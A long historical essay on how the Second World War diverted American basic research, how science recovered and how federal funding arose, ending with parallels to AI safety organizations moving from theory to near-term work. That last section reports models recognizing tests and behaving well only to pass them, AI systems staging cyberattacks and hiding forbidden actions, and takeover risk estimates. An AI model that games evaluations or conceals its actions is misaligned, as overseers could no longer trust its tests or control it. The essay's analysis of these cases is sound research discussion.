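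The estimates for bachelor's degrees are harder to reconcile, because the Moe committee didn't explain how it calculated its figure of 150,000. It must have counted a broad range of fields. American colleges awarded only about 16,000 bachelor's degrees in the natural sciences in 1941, so even five years without any graduates would have left a deficit of about 80,000. Including engineering, medicine, nursing, agriculture and similar subjects raises the 1941 total above 50,000, which makes 150,000 a little under three years' output.

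Steelman may have counted fewer of these applied subjects. His 90,000 is still more than five years' worth of natural science degrees, so he probably included at least some engineers. The date may matter too, since by 1947 some veterans had finished courses that the war had interrupted.

Both men also had to assume what would have happened without a war. Science doctorates had risen from about 1,400 a year in 1934–38 to nearly 1,900 in 1941, and Steelman assumed that such trends would have continued. That may be too optimistic for bachelor's degrees, and some of those he counted as missing might not have been awarded even without the war. Americans had fewer children during the Depression, and the Moe committee noted that the number of people reaching college age would fall over the next seven to ten years.

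The 5,000 lost doctorates equal about 2.6 years of output at the 1941 rate. This is similar to the three-year delay in physics estimated by counting the established physicists who left for war work. The loss was substantial but did not amount to a whole generation of scientists. The country had about 45,000 scientists and engineers with doctorates in 1950, so 5,000 more would have increased their number by about a ninth.

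The institute's figures also suggest that doctoral training stopped later than Bush implied. At the 1941 rate, universities would have awarded about 7,600 science doctorates from 1941 through 1944, and the institute estimated that only 1,624 of these were missing. Universities therefore still awarded roughly four fifths of the expected doctorates, probably because students who were close to finishing in 1941 did so. The institute put the loss for 1945 alone at 1,751, nearly a full year's output. By then the students who should have been finishing were in the Army or in war laboratories.

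### The recovery after 1945

The Moe committee predicted that graduate schools would not produce significant numbers of new researchers for at least six years after the war, because training an 18-year-old to become a researcher takes at least that long. By that reasoning, the recovery could not have begun before 1951.

In physics, the recovery began almost immediately. Kaiser (2012), in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, calculated that the yearly number of American physics doctorates doubled every 1.7 years between 1945 and 1951, a more than elevenfold increase in six years. At the pace of the 1930s, doubling would have taken 18 years. Much of the postwar growth was a rebound from the wartime low, so the actual number of doctorates matters more than the growth rate.

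*New APS Division of Chemical Physics* (1950), a set of news items in *Physics Today*, included the 1949–50 results of Marsh White's annual survey of physics departments. White counted 12,670 undergraduates majoring in physics and 5,560 graduate students, more than twice the prewar total. A government inventory in December 1942 had found only about 900 graduate students in physics. Universities awarded 275 physics doctorates in 1948–49, and White expected substantially more the following year.

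American universities had awarded an average of 160 physics doctorates a year from 1935 to 1940, with a high of 191 in 1940. If output had grown from that high at the pace of the 1930s, it would have reached about 270 in 1949. The actual figure of 275 was therefore already back on the prewar trend, four years after the war and two years before the Moe committee thought that recovery could start. (The trend is a little higher if one uses the average growth from 1890 to 1941, when the number of physics doctorates doubled every 13 years. It would then have reached about 310.)

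The committee probably erred by thinking mainly about 18-year-olds. A student who had left for Los Alamos or the Army two years into a doctorate did not have to start over in 1945, and some students who had worked in war laboratories came back knowing more physics than when they left.

As with papers, making up the missing degrees would take a period of output above the trend. The figures from Kaiser and White give a rough estimate of how long that took. Suppose that physics doctorates grew steadily at Kaiser's rate, reached White's figure of 275 in 1949, and leveled off after 1951. Starting from the institute's 411 missing doctorates and measured against the slower prewar trend, the physics deficit would have peaked at almost 800 in 1948 and disappeared around 1952. Slower growth after 1949 would have delayed its disappearance by a year or two. The institute, by contrast, had forecast a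 deficit of 2,000 by 1955.

So physicists did make up the missing degrees, at least in number, though the people earning them were not necessarily the same. Some students died in the war and others never went back to science, while people who might not otherwise have gone to college took their places. The later degrees did not make up the lost years of research in the same way. A physicist who earned a doctorate in 1950 instead of 1945 would add one to the count of degrees, but would have had five fewer years to do research by any later date.

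Physics is also the most favorable case, since Kaiser found that it grew nearly twice as fast as chemistry between 1945 and 1951 and faster than every other field. Chemistry and the biological sciences made up more than two thirds of the deficit the institute had forecast, and they probably recovered more slowly. Still, there is little sign of permanent damage. For about forty years up to 1961, the share of young Americans earning doctorates in science and engineering doubled roughly every twelve years, despite the Depression and the war.

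### Veterans and the continuing shortage

Much of the recovery depended on veterans. The Servicemen's Readjustment Act of 1944 (the GI Bill) paid for their education, and Stone reports that more than 2,232,000 of them attended college under it. The Moe committee had doubted that the law would produce enough scientists. It guaranteed most veterans only one year of study, and any further support depended on how long they had served, so the youngest men, whose education the draft had cut off earliest, would receive the least.

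The committee wanted the government to choose about 5,000 talented veterans from each birth year and pay for up to six years of scientific education. It also wanted the Army and Navy to order as many as 100,000 promising students, by name, back to American campuses. It rejected asking for volunteers because it thought many of the best students would stay in the ranks to avoid seeming to shirk their duty.

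Stone argues that the GI Bill could not solve the problem, since its main purpose was to keep veterans from all looking for work at once, and it did nothing to steer them toward science. This describes the law fairly, but physics enrollments suggest that many veterans did not need steering. The war had made physics famous, and jobs were plentiful.

Officials still described a serious shortage. In October 1947 Truman said that a lack of highly trained scientists set the limits of the nation's scientific progress (Truman Library, 1947). A commission of engineering societies thought the country needed 30,000 new engineers a year and might get as few as 12,000 by 1952.

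These complaints are weaker evidence of wartime damage than they seem, because employers can also run short of scientists when they want to hire more of them than before. Demand was growing very fast. Kaiser notes that the number of Americans with doctorates in science and engineering rose by 136 percent between 1950 and 1963, while the labor force grew by about 17 percent. The training deficit made the shortage worse in the late 1940s, but employers would probably have complained of a shortage in the 1950s even if every student had stayed in school during the war.

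### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings in Germany

In Germany, by comparison, the loss of scientists was permanent. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) compares the value of scientists with that of buildings and equipment at German universities. The Nazi government dismissed scientists, mostly because they were Jewish or because of their politics, and Allied bombing later destroyed some facilities. Some departments lost many scientists and others few or none, and the bomb damage was also very uneven. Neither loss depended on how productive anyone expected a department to become, so Waldinger could treat later differences in output as effects of the losses.

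Losing 10 percent of its scientists to dismissal reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, compared with 0.05 for losing 10 percent of its facilities to bombing. (A standard deviation measures how much output typically varied.) Departments recovered from the bombing, but the dismissals still reduced output in the long run.

Waldinger found much larger losses where the dismissed scientists were leaders in their fields, because leading scientists attract other successful ones. A department that lost a leader was therefore likely to make weaker appointments for years afterwards. Losing a laboratory did not have this effect, because the scientists who could use a new one were still there.

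This seems to support Bush, who cared more about trained people than about equipment, but the American loss was less permanent. The dismissed German scientists generally did not get their posts back, whereas most American physicists returned to universities eager to expand. The leading scientists who attract others were back at work by 1946, many with new skills and better funding. In this respect, wartime diversion was more like the bombing than the dismissals, because it interrupted research without removing the people who could restart it.

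The war's effect on students is less certain. Waldinger's results suggest that if the war permanently turned a few future leaders away from science, the damage could have been large and lasting, and counts of degrees would not reveal it. There is no good way to identify people who might have become great physicists. Still, physics had more students than ever after the war, which one might not expect if many such people had been lost.

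### Student deferment

The draft returned in 1948, and Trytten urged Congress to keep scientists and science students out of it. General Lewis Hershey, head of the Selective Service System, appointed six committees to advise him, with Trytten as general chairman. The committees submitted their joint report in October 1950, a few months after the Korean War began. *New APS Division of Chemical Physics* reprints the report in full.

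Under their plan, a student could postpone military service if he had good enough grades and a score equivalent to at least 120 on the Army's general classification test. A sophomore had to have ranked in the top half of his class the year before, a junior in the top two thirds and a senior in the top three quarters. A new graduate student had to have finished in the top half of his final college class. A deferred student would become liable for service again four months after completing his training unless he was using it in essential work. The committees estimated that the plan would defer at most an additional 3 percent of the men in any age group.

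They considered three simpler policies and rejected them all:

- Deferring every college student would leave the military unable to call on more of them if the emergency grew.
- Drafting students for 21 months and sending them to college afterwards would virtually stop the supply of new specialists for at least two years, and many would never go back to their studies.
- Deferring only students in "essential" subjects would require officials to know which subjects the next emergency would make essential.

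The last objection is a good one and is based on the experience of the previous war. In 1938, few officials would have listed nuclear physics as an essential subject.

The committees justified their plan partly by saying that the Second World War had already left the country with a serious shortage of trained scientists. White's survey, which *Physics Today* printed on the same page as the opening of their report, showed physics enrollments at more than double the prewar level. The argument for deferment would hold even if the shortage were temporary, however, because a shortage that universities could make up in seven years would still be dangerous if another major war began in that time.

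The government later deferred college students, and Stone argues that this raised the prestige of science degrees among Americans at the expense of degrees in the humanities and social sciences, although the committees had refused to favor any subject. Deferment also increased the advantages of young men who could afford college over those who could not, many of them poor or from minority groups. The committees had foreseen this problem, but argued that the country should address unequal access to college directly, through national scholarships for anyone with the ability, rather than adopt a draft policy that wasted trained people.

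## The postwar funding of basic research

Vannevar Bush asked for national scholarships in 1945, but his main aim was a permanent federal agency to pay for basic research. Within a few years the government was paying for a great deal of it, though mostly through other agencies that had their own reasons. It is fairly easy to judge how much these funding arrangements owed to the belief that the war had depleted science, but much harder to judge whether the money repaired the damage.

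### Bush's proposal

Bush wanted Congress to put the whole program under one National Research Foundation. The President would appoint about nine members from outside the government, and they would choose a director. Five divisions would cover medicine, the natural sciences, national defense, scholarships and publications. Bush preferred a single agency because he thought the sciences depended on one another and expected much medical progress to come from chemistry. He also wanted to keep the foundation apart from departments with practical work to do, because he believed research "will always suffer when put in competition with operations."

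He set out five principles for the foundation:

- It should have stable funds, so that it could commit money for five years or longer.
- The President should choose its members only for their interest in science and their ability to promote it.
- It should pay outside institutions through contracts or grants and run no laboratories itself.
- Universities and institutes should control their own policies, staff and methods, and the scope of their research.
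- It should answer to the President and Congress.

OSRD had also paid outside institutions, but through short contracts for work on problems that came out of the war. Bush wanted to keep paying universities without the deadlines and most of the direction. According to Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, supporters of an earlier version of the plan wanted the foundation to have an endowment that Congress would need to refill only at long intervals. Bush put the foundation back into the ordinary budget process but kept the idea that its board should choose the director.

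He estimated that basic research in universities and institutes, along with some applied research in the public interest, would cost about $10 million a year at first and perhaps $50 million after five years. Medical research would cost up to $5 million in the first year and perhaps $20 million later. Scholarships and fellowships would cost about $30 million a year once fully running, and *Time* listed another $20 million for defense research. *The National Science Foundation*, a short history by the agency's historian, Mazuzan, gives the total as $33.5 million for the first year and $122.5 million for the fifth. The full program would have cost about a quarter less than OSRD spent in its most expensive year. But the $50 million alone was well above the $31 million that colleges and universities had spent on all their research in 1940.

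### Which of Bush's arguments needed depletion

Several of Bush's arguments would have been just as good if the war had never interrupted basic research. The clearest example is his comparison of research spending in 1930 and 1940:

| Source of spending | 1930 | 1940 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | $116 million | $240 million | +107% |
| Government | $24 million | $69 million | +188% |
| Colleges and universities | $20 million | $31 million | +55% |
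| Research institutes | $5.2 million | $4.5 million | −13% |

Industry and government more than doubled their spending, while colleges and universities increased theirs by about half. Bush regarded nearly all industrial and government research as applied, so he thought it was outgrowing the basic research it depended on. Industry and government spent 5.6 times as much as universities and institutes in 1930 and 8.7 times as much in 1940. Bush rounded these ratios up to six and "nearly ten," which makes the change look a little larger. Universities and institutes would have needed about $20 million more in 1940 to restore the 1930 ratio, which is within the range Bush proposed for the natural sciences.

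The figures are rough, as Bush admitted, and nobody knows what the right ratio would have been. Any number of engineers can use the same discovery, so applied research can grow for some time without equal growth in basic research. But the comparison shows that Bush was worried about a trend of the 1930s, which OSRD could not have caused.

He also argued that industry would neglect basic research because it was not commercial, that medical schools' income from gifts and endowments was shrinking while their costs rose, and that the armed forces needed research in peacetime. None of these arguments depended on the war having depleted basic science, and neither did his remark that wartime medicine had relied on a large backlog of research. According to the Manhattan Institute, he reasoned that prewar basic research had led to wartime inventions, so peacetime research could lead to later ones.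 That reasoning holds however much of the backlog the war had used.

Depletion was more important to Bush's argument in his chapters on returning scientists to peacetime work and training new ones. It was most important to the argument of W. W. Palmer's medical committee, which reported that the war had forced researchers to set aside much of their fundamental work. The committee wrote that the loss of staff and students had left medical science "barren and without the seed to produce a new generation of investigators," an image very close to that of seed corn. Isaiah Bowman's committee on science and the public welfare instead opened its summary with the value of research to security, health and prosperity, and called creative research an "inexhaustible national resource."

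A wartime loss is also a weak reason for a permanent agency, since a temporary program could repair it. The size of Bush's fellowship program suggests that repairing the loss was not its main purpose. He proposed only 300 new graduate fellowships a year, or about 3,000 in ten years, against a forecast deficit of 17,000 advanced degrees. He expected returning veterans to make up more of the deficit than the fellowships would.

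Depletion was a better argument for acting quickly, and it made a good news story. *Time* put it first among Bush's arguments, ahead of jobs and foreign trade, so many readers may have overestimated how much the case for the foundation depended on it.

### The dispute with Kilgore

Harley Kilgore, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, proposed a peacetime science agency before Bush did. He introduced bills in 1942, 1943 and 1945 to create a National Science Foundation. Kevles, in *The Crisis of Contemporary Science* (1995), describes him as a small-town lawyer who admitted his "utter, absolute ignorance" of science but had learned its importance from wartime hearings. Kilgore wanted the government to plan research for social purposes, such as helping small businesses, controlling pollution and bringing cheap electricity to rural areas, and these aims did not depend on whether the war had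 harmed science.

Kilgore and Bush agreed that the government should pay for research after the war, mostly through one agency, but they disagreed about nearly everything else. Kilgore wanted to support applied research and the social sciences as well, and to spread at least some of the money across the country. He also wanted to make discoveries a national resource that private owners could not patent (Backhouse and Maas, *A Road Not Taken*, 2017). Bush wanted to fund the best investigators wherever they worked, and he left out the social sciences. He would have let institutions keep their patents as long as the government could use the inventions for its own purposes without paying royalties.

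The worst dispute was over who would control the agency. In 1947 Congress passed a bill close to what Bush wanted. It gave the foundation's powers to 24 part-time members, who had to meet only once a year. They would elect nine of themselves to an executive committee, which would normally appoint the director.

President Truman vetoed the bill. In a message published by the Truman Library (1947), he objected that a President could not hold the foundation's members or director responsible, and that most of the members would come from institutions eligible for its grants. He wrote that the plan implied "a distinct lack of faith in democratic processes." He did not dispute the need for basic research, and he pointed out that scientists would lose little funding in the short run. The bill provided no new money, only funds that other agencies might transfer to the foundation, and those agencies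 would continue to support research without it.

On 10 May 1950, Truman signed a revised bill creating the National Science Foundation. It let the President appoint the director as well as the 24 board members. The law also required the foundation to avoid "undue concentration" of its money but did not define the phrase. The compromise gave Kilgore's side presidential control and Bush's side an agency that mainly supported basic research in universities.

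### Kevles's political reading

Kevles argues that this contest explains much about Bush's report. In his account, Bush persuaded Roosevelt to request it partly to head off Kilgore. According to Mazuzan, Bush also arranged for Senator Warren Magnuson to introduce a bill based on the report the day the White House released it. Kevles had set out his view earlier in *The Debate Over Postwar Research Policy, 1942-1945* (1975), which he subtitled a political interpretation of the report. Kleinman, in *Politics on the Endless Frontier*, similarly emphasizes how a small group of elite scientists shaped the foundation.

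The warning about depletion probably helped Bush in his contest with Kilgore. Both men wanted public money for science, but they disagreed about what it should fund and who should decide. If the war had depleted basic research in particular, Congress had a reason to give it priority. Scientists could then argue that only they could choose well which basic research to fund.

Bush had an interest in the outcome, but his warning could still be true. Counts of papers and A. N. Richards's testimony give it some independent support, and Kevles does not accuse Bush of inventing it. Bush's interest is a better reason to doubt the parts of the warning that nobody could check in 1945, such as how long the damage would last.

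The political reading can also make the two sides look more united than they were. Bush's biographer described most of the advisory committees as friends who went along with his ideas, but Backhouse and Maas found that this was not true of the Bowman committee. Its staff economists and historians argued for a different position than its scientists did, and they changed the final report. Many scientists outside the committees also disagreed with Bush. The historian Jessica Wang, quoted in JSTOR Daily's *Science in War, Science in Peace*, describes liberal and left-wing scientists who wanted the public, through the President, to set the agency's goals.

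### Who paid for basic research

While Congress argued, other agencies took over much of what Bush had planned for the foundation. The Navy won legal approval for an Office of Naval Research (ONR) in 1946. Its main purpose was to support research the Navy could use, but it also supported astronomers, botanists, logicians and psychologists. It let them publish their results openly and asked leading scientists to judge the projects. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, took over the Manhattan Project's facilities in January 1947 and paid for basic research and fellowships, mostly in physics.

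The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had played little part in the wartime research program. Sampat recounts in *Taking Stock* that NIH officials maneuvered to take over 46 leftover CMR contracts in 1946, which began the agency's grants program. They put Cassius Van Slyke, a health service officer recovering from a heart attack, in charge and assured him the job would never take more than two hours a day. The NIH budget then rose from $3.4 million in 1946 to $81.1 million in 1955.

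The National Science Foundation (NSF) started with much less. Truman approved its first budget, of $225,000, in September 1950, according to an NSF chronology. For its first full year, the foundation asked for nearly $15 million, the most the law allowed, and its director told the government this was the minimum it needed. Congress gave it $3.5 million, about a tenth of what Bush had proposed for the first year, even before allowing for inflation.

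The table shows how the money was divided. It gives shares rather than total budgets for the armed services and the AEC, because their budgets combined basic research with weapons work.

| Agency | Start | Early funding |
|---|---|---|
| Armed services, including ONR | ONR in 1946 | About a third of universities' federal research and development money |
| AEC | 1947 | Most of the rest of that money |
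| NIH | First grants program in 1946 | Total budget of $3.4 million in 1946 and $81.1 million in 1955 |
| NSF | 1950 | $225,000 in its first year and $3.5 million in its second |

Kevles estimates that the armed services and the AEC supplied some 90 percent of federal money for research and development. The defense research budget reached $3.1 billion in fiscal 1953, during the Korean War. Most of that went to developing equipment, but even 2 percent of it spent on basic research would have come to $62 million, more than Bush had wanted for the natural sciences after five years.

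Bush had opposed military domination of science in peacetime. Kevles nevertheless thinks the system worked much as Bush had proposed, because the military listened to leading scientists about what was worth studying and paid the people they considered most capable. This is less reassuring if, as Paul Forman argues, military money redirected physics.

Belief in depletion had some influence on these agencies. When Van Slyke advertised the NIH grants in the journal *Science* in December 1946, he wrote that wartime researchers had often had to sacrifice fundamental work to reach specific goals quickly. But that belief explains little of the money that followed. The armed services funded research because they wanted better weapons and access to new discoveries. NIH grew partly because of campaigners such as Mary Lasker, who turned to medical research after failing to win national health insurance.

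By 1950 the official argument had almost reversed. In his signing statement, Truman said Bush's foundation was to help maintain "our wartime momentum in scientific progress" (Truman Library 1950). He spoke of keeping the country's lead in science rather than replacing what the war had used up. Mazuzan concludes that the five-year debate was always about how, never whether, the government should support science. The government would therefore probably have paid for science without Bush's warning, though it might have put less emphasis on basic research.

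### Whether the money repaired the loss

The National Science Foundation came too late to cause the recovery from the war. Publication was already returning toward its prewar trend in the late 1940s, and the number of new physics doctorates was back on trend by 1949, but the foundation's first full-year budget did not begin until July 1951. By then, the Navy and the AEC had been paying physicists for several years, and the GI Bill had been paying students. Federal money as a whole could therefore still have had a large effect on the recovery.

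Much of the recovery would probably have happened anyway, as it did after the First World War. The rapid rise in physics doctorates in Britain and Canada also suggests that American agencies do not fully explain it.

Physics received a great deal of federal money, but the money may not explain the field's growth. Physics had further to rebound than most fields, so one would expect it to grow fast even if the money made little difference.

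Money is more likely to explain the faster growth of later decades. Between 1957 and 1967, federal spending on research and development quadrupled to some $16.5 billion a year, including more than $2 billion for basic research. This went far beyond repairing wartime losses. By 1963, Bush was telling Congress that the research program was "overextended" and would support mediocre work.

To separate natural recovery from the effect of funding, historians would need to compare fields that suffered similar losses during the war but received very different amounts of money after it. Suppose that two fields had both fallen to 20 percent of their prewar trend by 1945. By 1950, the well-funded field has reached 95 percent of its trend and the poorly funded one 60 percent. The effect of the difference in funding would be:

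$$(95 - 20) - (60 - 20) = 35 \text{ percentage points}$$

The other 40 points of recovery would have happened without the extra money. If both fields had reached 95 percent, the extra money would have made no difference to the recovery, although it might still have affected later growth.

This calculation assumes that the two fields would have recovered equally fast with equal funding. Agencies may have favored fields that were already promising, which would make their money look more effective than it was. Scientists might also have moved from the poorly funded field to the better funded one, in which case science as a whole gained less than the comparison suggests.

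A better test would use money that reached some fields late for reasons unrelated to their prospects. The 1947 veto probably does not provide such a test, even though Truman objected to the foundation's organization and not to any field of research. The bill he vetoed contained no new money, and ONR was already supporting subjects as far from naval warfare as botany and logic, so a field that went without federal support because of the veto would be hard to find.

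Records of individual proposals might be more useful. The foundation's staff often had to choose between proposals that seemed equally good, so historians could compare the later work of applicants who narrowly won a grant with that of applicants who narrowly missed one. To study the recovery, they would need similar records from ONR and NIH for the late 1940s, because physics had largely recovered before the foundation made many grants.

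## What the history suggests for AI safety organizations

Bush thought that basic research would suffer whenever it had to compete with operations, and some AI safety organizations now face that competition. Their researchers work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and there are plenty of urgent problems with the systems already in use. Several teams have moved toward near-term empirical safety work: experiments, tests and fixes on AI models that exist now or soon will. This could leave fewer people for foundational safety work, research on the general theory and concepts of alignment that does not depend on a present model or deadline. The seed corn worry, applied to AI, is that researchers will use up existing ideas while too few people produce new ones or learn how to.

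### How safety organizations divide their effort

The broadest public estimates come from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey that groups the field into research agendas and includes a guess at how many people work full-time on each. *Reverse engineering*, a page on the survey's website, adds a figure for attempts to fully explain how neural networks work.

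| Kind of work | Estimated full-time staff, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (correcting a model's behavior, mostly by further training) | More than 500 |
| Reverse engineering of neural networks | 100–200 |
| Pragmatic interpretability (using simple tools to look inside models and solve specific safety problems) | 30–60 |
| Eight theory agendas added together | 14–73 |

Arb Research spent only about two hours on each agenda, so these figures are rough. The 500 covers teams at most of the large AI companies, and much of their work probably makes products more useful as well as safer. The total for theory may count some people twice and omits agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents and goals are. Even so, iterative alignment had at least about seven times as many people as the theory agendas.

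The reverse engineers are hard to classify. They experiment on existing models, but many do it simply to understand them, which is basic research by Bush's definition. The field therefore does more basic research than the figure for theory suggests.

Two of the best-known teams in this area have since changed direction. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering and would work on specific safety problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. That team had mainly aimed to understand fully how neural networks work. It now favors research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, although it still does some basic science on how models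 think and generalize. Arb Research's figures for 2025 may therefore overstate how many people still work on reverse engineering.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit, does mainly theoretical work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) supports theory through its Alignment Project, which has raised £27 million from governments, companies and charities. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round attracted more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The winners include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and a Stanford group testing a more predictable way to train models. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists priorities ranging from cryptography to benchmark design, so only part of the money pays for foundational work. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million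 of the £27 million, although Arb Research found that the company had no public alignment agenda of its own.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was for years one of the main centers of theoretical work. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, commented on the DeepMind post that MIRI and a few others had once aimed for a fundamental understanding of intelligence, but that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, no longer thought this was plausible.

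None of the large teams appears to put all its effort into near-term work. Anthropic's alignment group may come closest, since Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes the group's work mainly as training, testing and overseeing the company's models. But Anthropic's interpretability team still does some basic research, and DeepMind's still pursues some projects out of curiosity. So far, these companies have changed how they divide their effort without completely abandoning basic questions.

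### Three positions on theory

Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, returned to run ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he argues for keeping some effort on theory because researchers have little else in reserve. He sees a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If they do, he writes, "existing work is buying time for us to develop another approach." He expects that time to be months or years, not decades, and thinks immediate threats would take up much of people's attention, so he wants researchers to do more of the thinking in advance.

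ARC is trying to explain neural networks the way physicists explain a surprising result. If simulated billiard balls keep gathering on one side of a table, someone can nearly always work out why, and then predict the result without running the simulation. Nobody can yet do this for a language model. To find out how often GPT-5.6 solves a type of math problem, researchers have to run it and count the correct answers. ARC hopes to find explanations automatically, use them to predict how a model will behave in new situations, and then train the model to behave better. Christiano thinks such explanations very probably exist, but he gives less than even odds that finding them will be practical.

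He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 percent, and estimates that its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 20 percent to 19.6 percent. A 10 percent chance of eliminating the risk completely would reduce it by 2 percentage points, about five times as much as he estimates. Like Bush, he has an interest in the outcome, since he was recruiting staff for ARC in the same post. Even so, he thinks the large majority of alignment work should go toward a scientific understanding of existing methods, with only "a bit of effort" on fundamentally new ones.

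Nanda and colleagues want researchers to work on real models and to measure their progress on practical tasks. Google DeepMind's summary of their post says they were "disappointed by the amount of progress" from ambitious interpretability research, including their own. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are extra models that break a network's internal activity into separate concepts. They improved technical scores but could not say what a better score meant. They learned more from trying to use the method. For example, they expected detectors based on sparse autoencoders to work better on unfamiliar data, but the detectors mostly did not.

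They contrast this with an episode at Anthropic. The company's tests suggested that misbehavior had fallen to zero in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become better at recognizing tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Lindsey's team found the internal pattern associated with recognizing a test and subtracted it, the rate of misbehavior rose to about 8 percent. Simple tools had repaired an important safety test, and sparse autoencoders, which are far more elaborate, did no better.

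This is an argument against research without a clear test of success, and sparse autoencoders were not pure theory. Nanda and colleagues say they would welcome a complex method if it verifiably worked, and they agree that "ideally, some fraction of the field" should do basic research out of curiosity. But they expect too many people to choose it, because researchers enjoy it.

Ngo objected that it is "nearly impossible" to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. Richards likewise doubted that Fleming could have discovered penicillin under a wartime contract. DeepMind's team tries to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is working, a much shorter period than OSRD's six-month contracts, although researchers can continue if they see signs of progress.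 Another commenter replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. The long history of efficiency gains in power stations supports that reply.

Lindsey argues that "interpretability is needed for present-day safety work." Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions that their developers had forbidden. Investigators need to know why a model acted as it did. Newer models can also solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more.

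Another reason to put off theory is that AI may soon supply it. In the introduction to *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Christiano, Patel (2026) wrote that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and that the hope is for AIs to find the solution. Christiano does not want to depend on this. In *Returning to ARC*, he warns that conceptual research by AI systems may remain "slop" that looks good in the short term. He also believes time is short, so his disagreement with people who put urgent work first is mainly about whether preparing now would still be useful in a crisis.

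### Whether AI safety has a backlog

The builders of radar and penicillin drew on decades of earlier science. The closest equivalent in AI safety would be ideas that researchers have worked out but not yet put to use. Some certainly exist, but the field is young, and much of its theory consists of open problems. One is how to detect information that a model has learned but that does not appear in its output. A solution would be very useful, but researchers still have to find it, as they still had to find the missing malaria drug in 1945.

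The backlog model shows why the size of the reserve matters. Suppose the field starts with 6 unused results instead of the 30 in the earlier example, while researchers again apply 6 a year and add 1:

$$\frac{B_0}{U-N} = \frac{6}{6-1} = 1.2 \text{ years}$$

The reserve runs out in just over a year. After that, researchers can apply only the one new result that appears each year.

| Years of diversion | First uses missed, reserve of 30 | First uses missed, reserve of 6 |
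|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 |
| 5 | 0 | 19 |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has counted the unused ideas in AI safety, and they would be even harder to count than unused discoveries in physics. But a diversion that did no visible harm to a field with a large reserve could stop new applications in a field with a small one.

As in the war, current success is a poor guide to how much of the reserve remains. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. The reserve is larger if the methods that work now will also work on later models in unfamiliar situations.

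Anthropic's evidence on whether alignment training generalizes is mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to look for training methods that reduce ten common failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, in longer behavioral audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In December, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly," because attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. These findings are compatible because some kinds of training seem to carry over much better than others. But unless researchers know why one kind carries over, they cannot safely assume that it will do so in a much more capable model. Finding out why is basic research that requires experiments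 on real models.

People can also underestimate a reserve. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that interpretability researchers misread early evidence as showing that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret in the image model that shaped this belief, but 99 to 100 percent were in later models with ordinary design improvements. If Cammarata is right, useful knowledge was within reach while leading teams were turning away from the search for it, somewhat as DDT sat in the chemical literature for decades.

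### How long the diversion might last

Scientists' war work ended with the war, but AI safety work has no such end date. Each new model may fail in new ways, so a team that always deals with urgent problems first might never get back to less urgent ones.

The diversion could end soon if AI systems take over the research. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that OpenAI expected to be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. He thought it could take from several months to several years. According to Patel, Christiano also sees a one in three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if there is no slowdown.

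On these forecasts, the diversion could be shorter than the war, but the field would have no time to recover afterwards. Even physics doctorates took about four years to return to their prewar trend. Short timelines are also a problem for foundational work that starts now. In the TRACES study, research with no practical aim was most common twenty to thirty years before the innovation it led to. Even with enormous resources, the atomic bomb took more than six years from the discovery of fission.

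Theory may move faster than that. One researcher wrote on ARC's website that its conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest since at least 2022. Christiano says ARC's approach is specific enough that the staff have a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months if it is going to fail. These are judgments by people inside ARC, but a theory that can be shown to fail within a year also answers much of DeepMind's objection to research that has no test.

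Whether AI can supply the theory depends partly on the kind of problem. Chen and colleagues built agents that search the literature, propose a training method, try it on a small model for about half an hour and keep improving it. The agents reduced all ten failures, and their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help.

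Chen and colleagues deliberately chose ten problems that already had public benchmarks, because researchers could measure success on them. They contrast these with problems on which human judges may not notice an AI's mistakes. OSRD's malaria program had a similar limit, since it improved on existing drugs but didn't produce the discovery its researchers most wanted.

For now, the agents' results suggest that AI can make a lot of progress on a question once people have made it precise enough for answers to be checked. This makes it less urgent for people to solve such problems themselves, but more useful for them to make vague problems precise. ARC is preparing for that division of labor. Its researchers already use AI extensively, and Christiano was hiring someone to automate as much of the technical work as possible.

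### Whether researchers could return to basic work

After the war, American physicists returned to departments that were planning to expand, and many found that questions from 1940 were still open. An AI safety researcher who leaves theory for a company team may have no similar place to return to. Some universities do theoretical safety work, and the Alignment Project funds academics to do it, but many of those academics come from other subjects and were not among the researchers who left theory for company teams.

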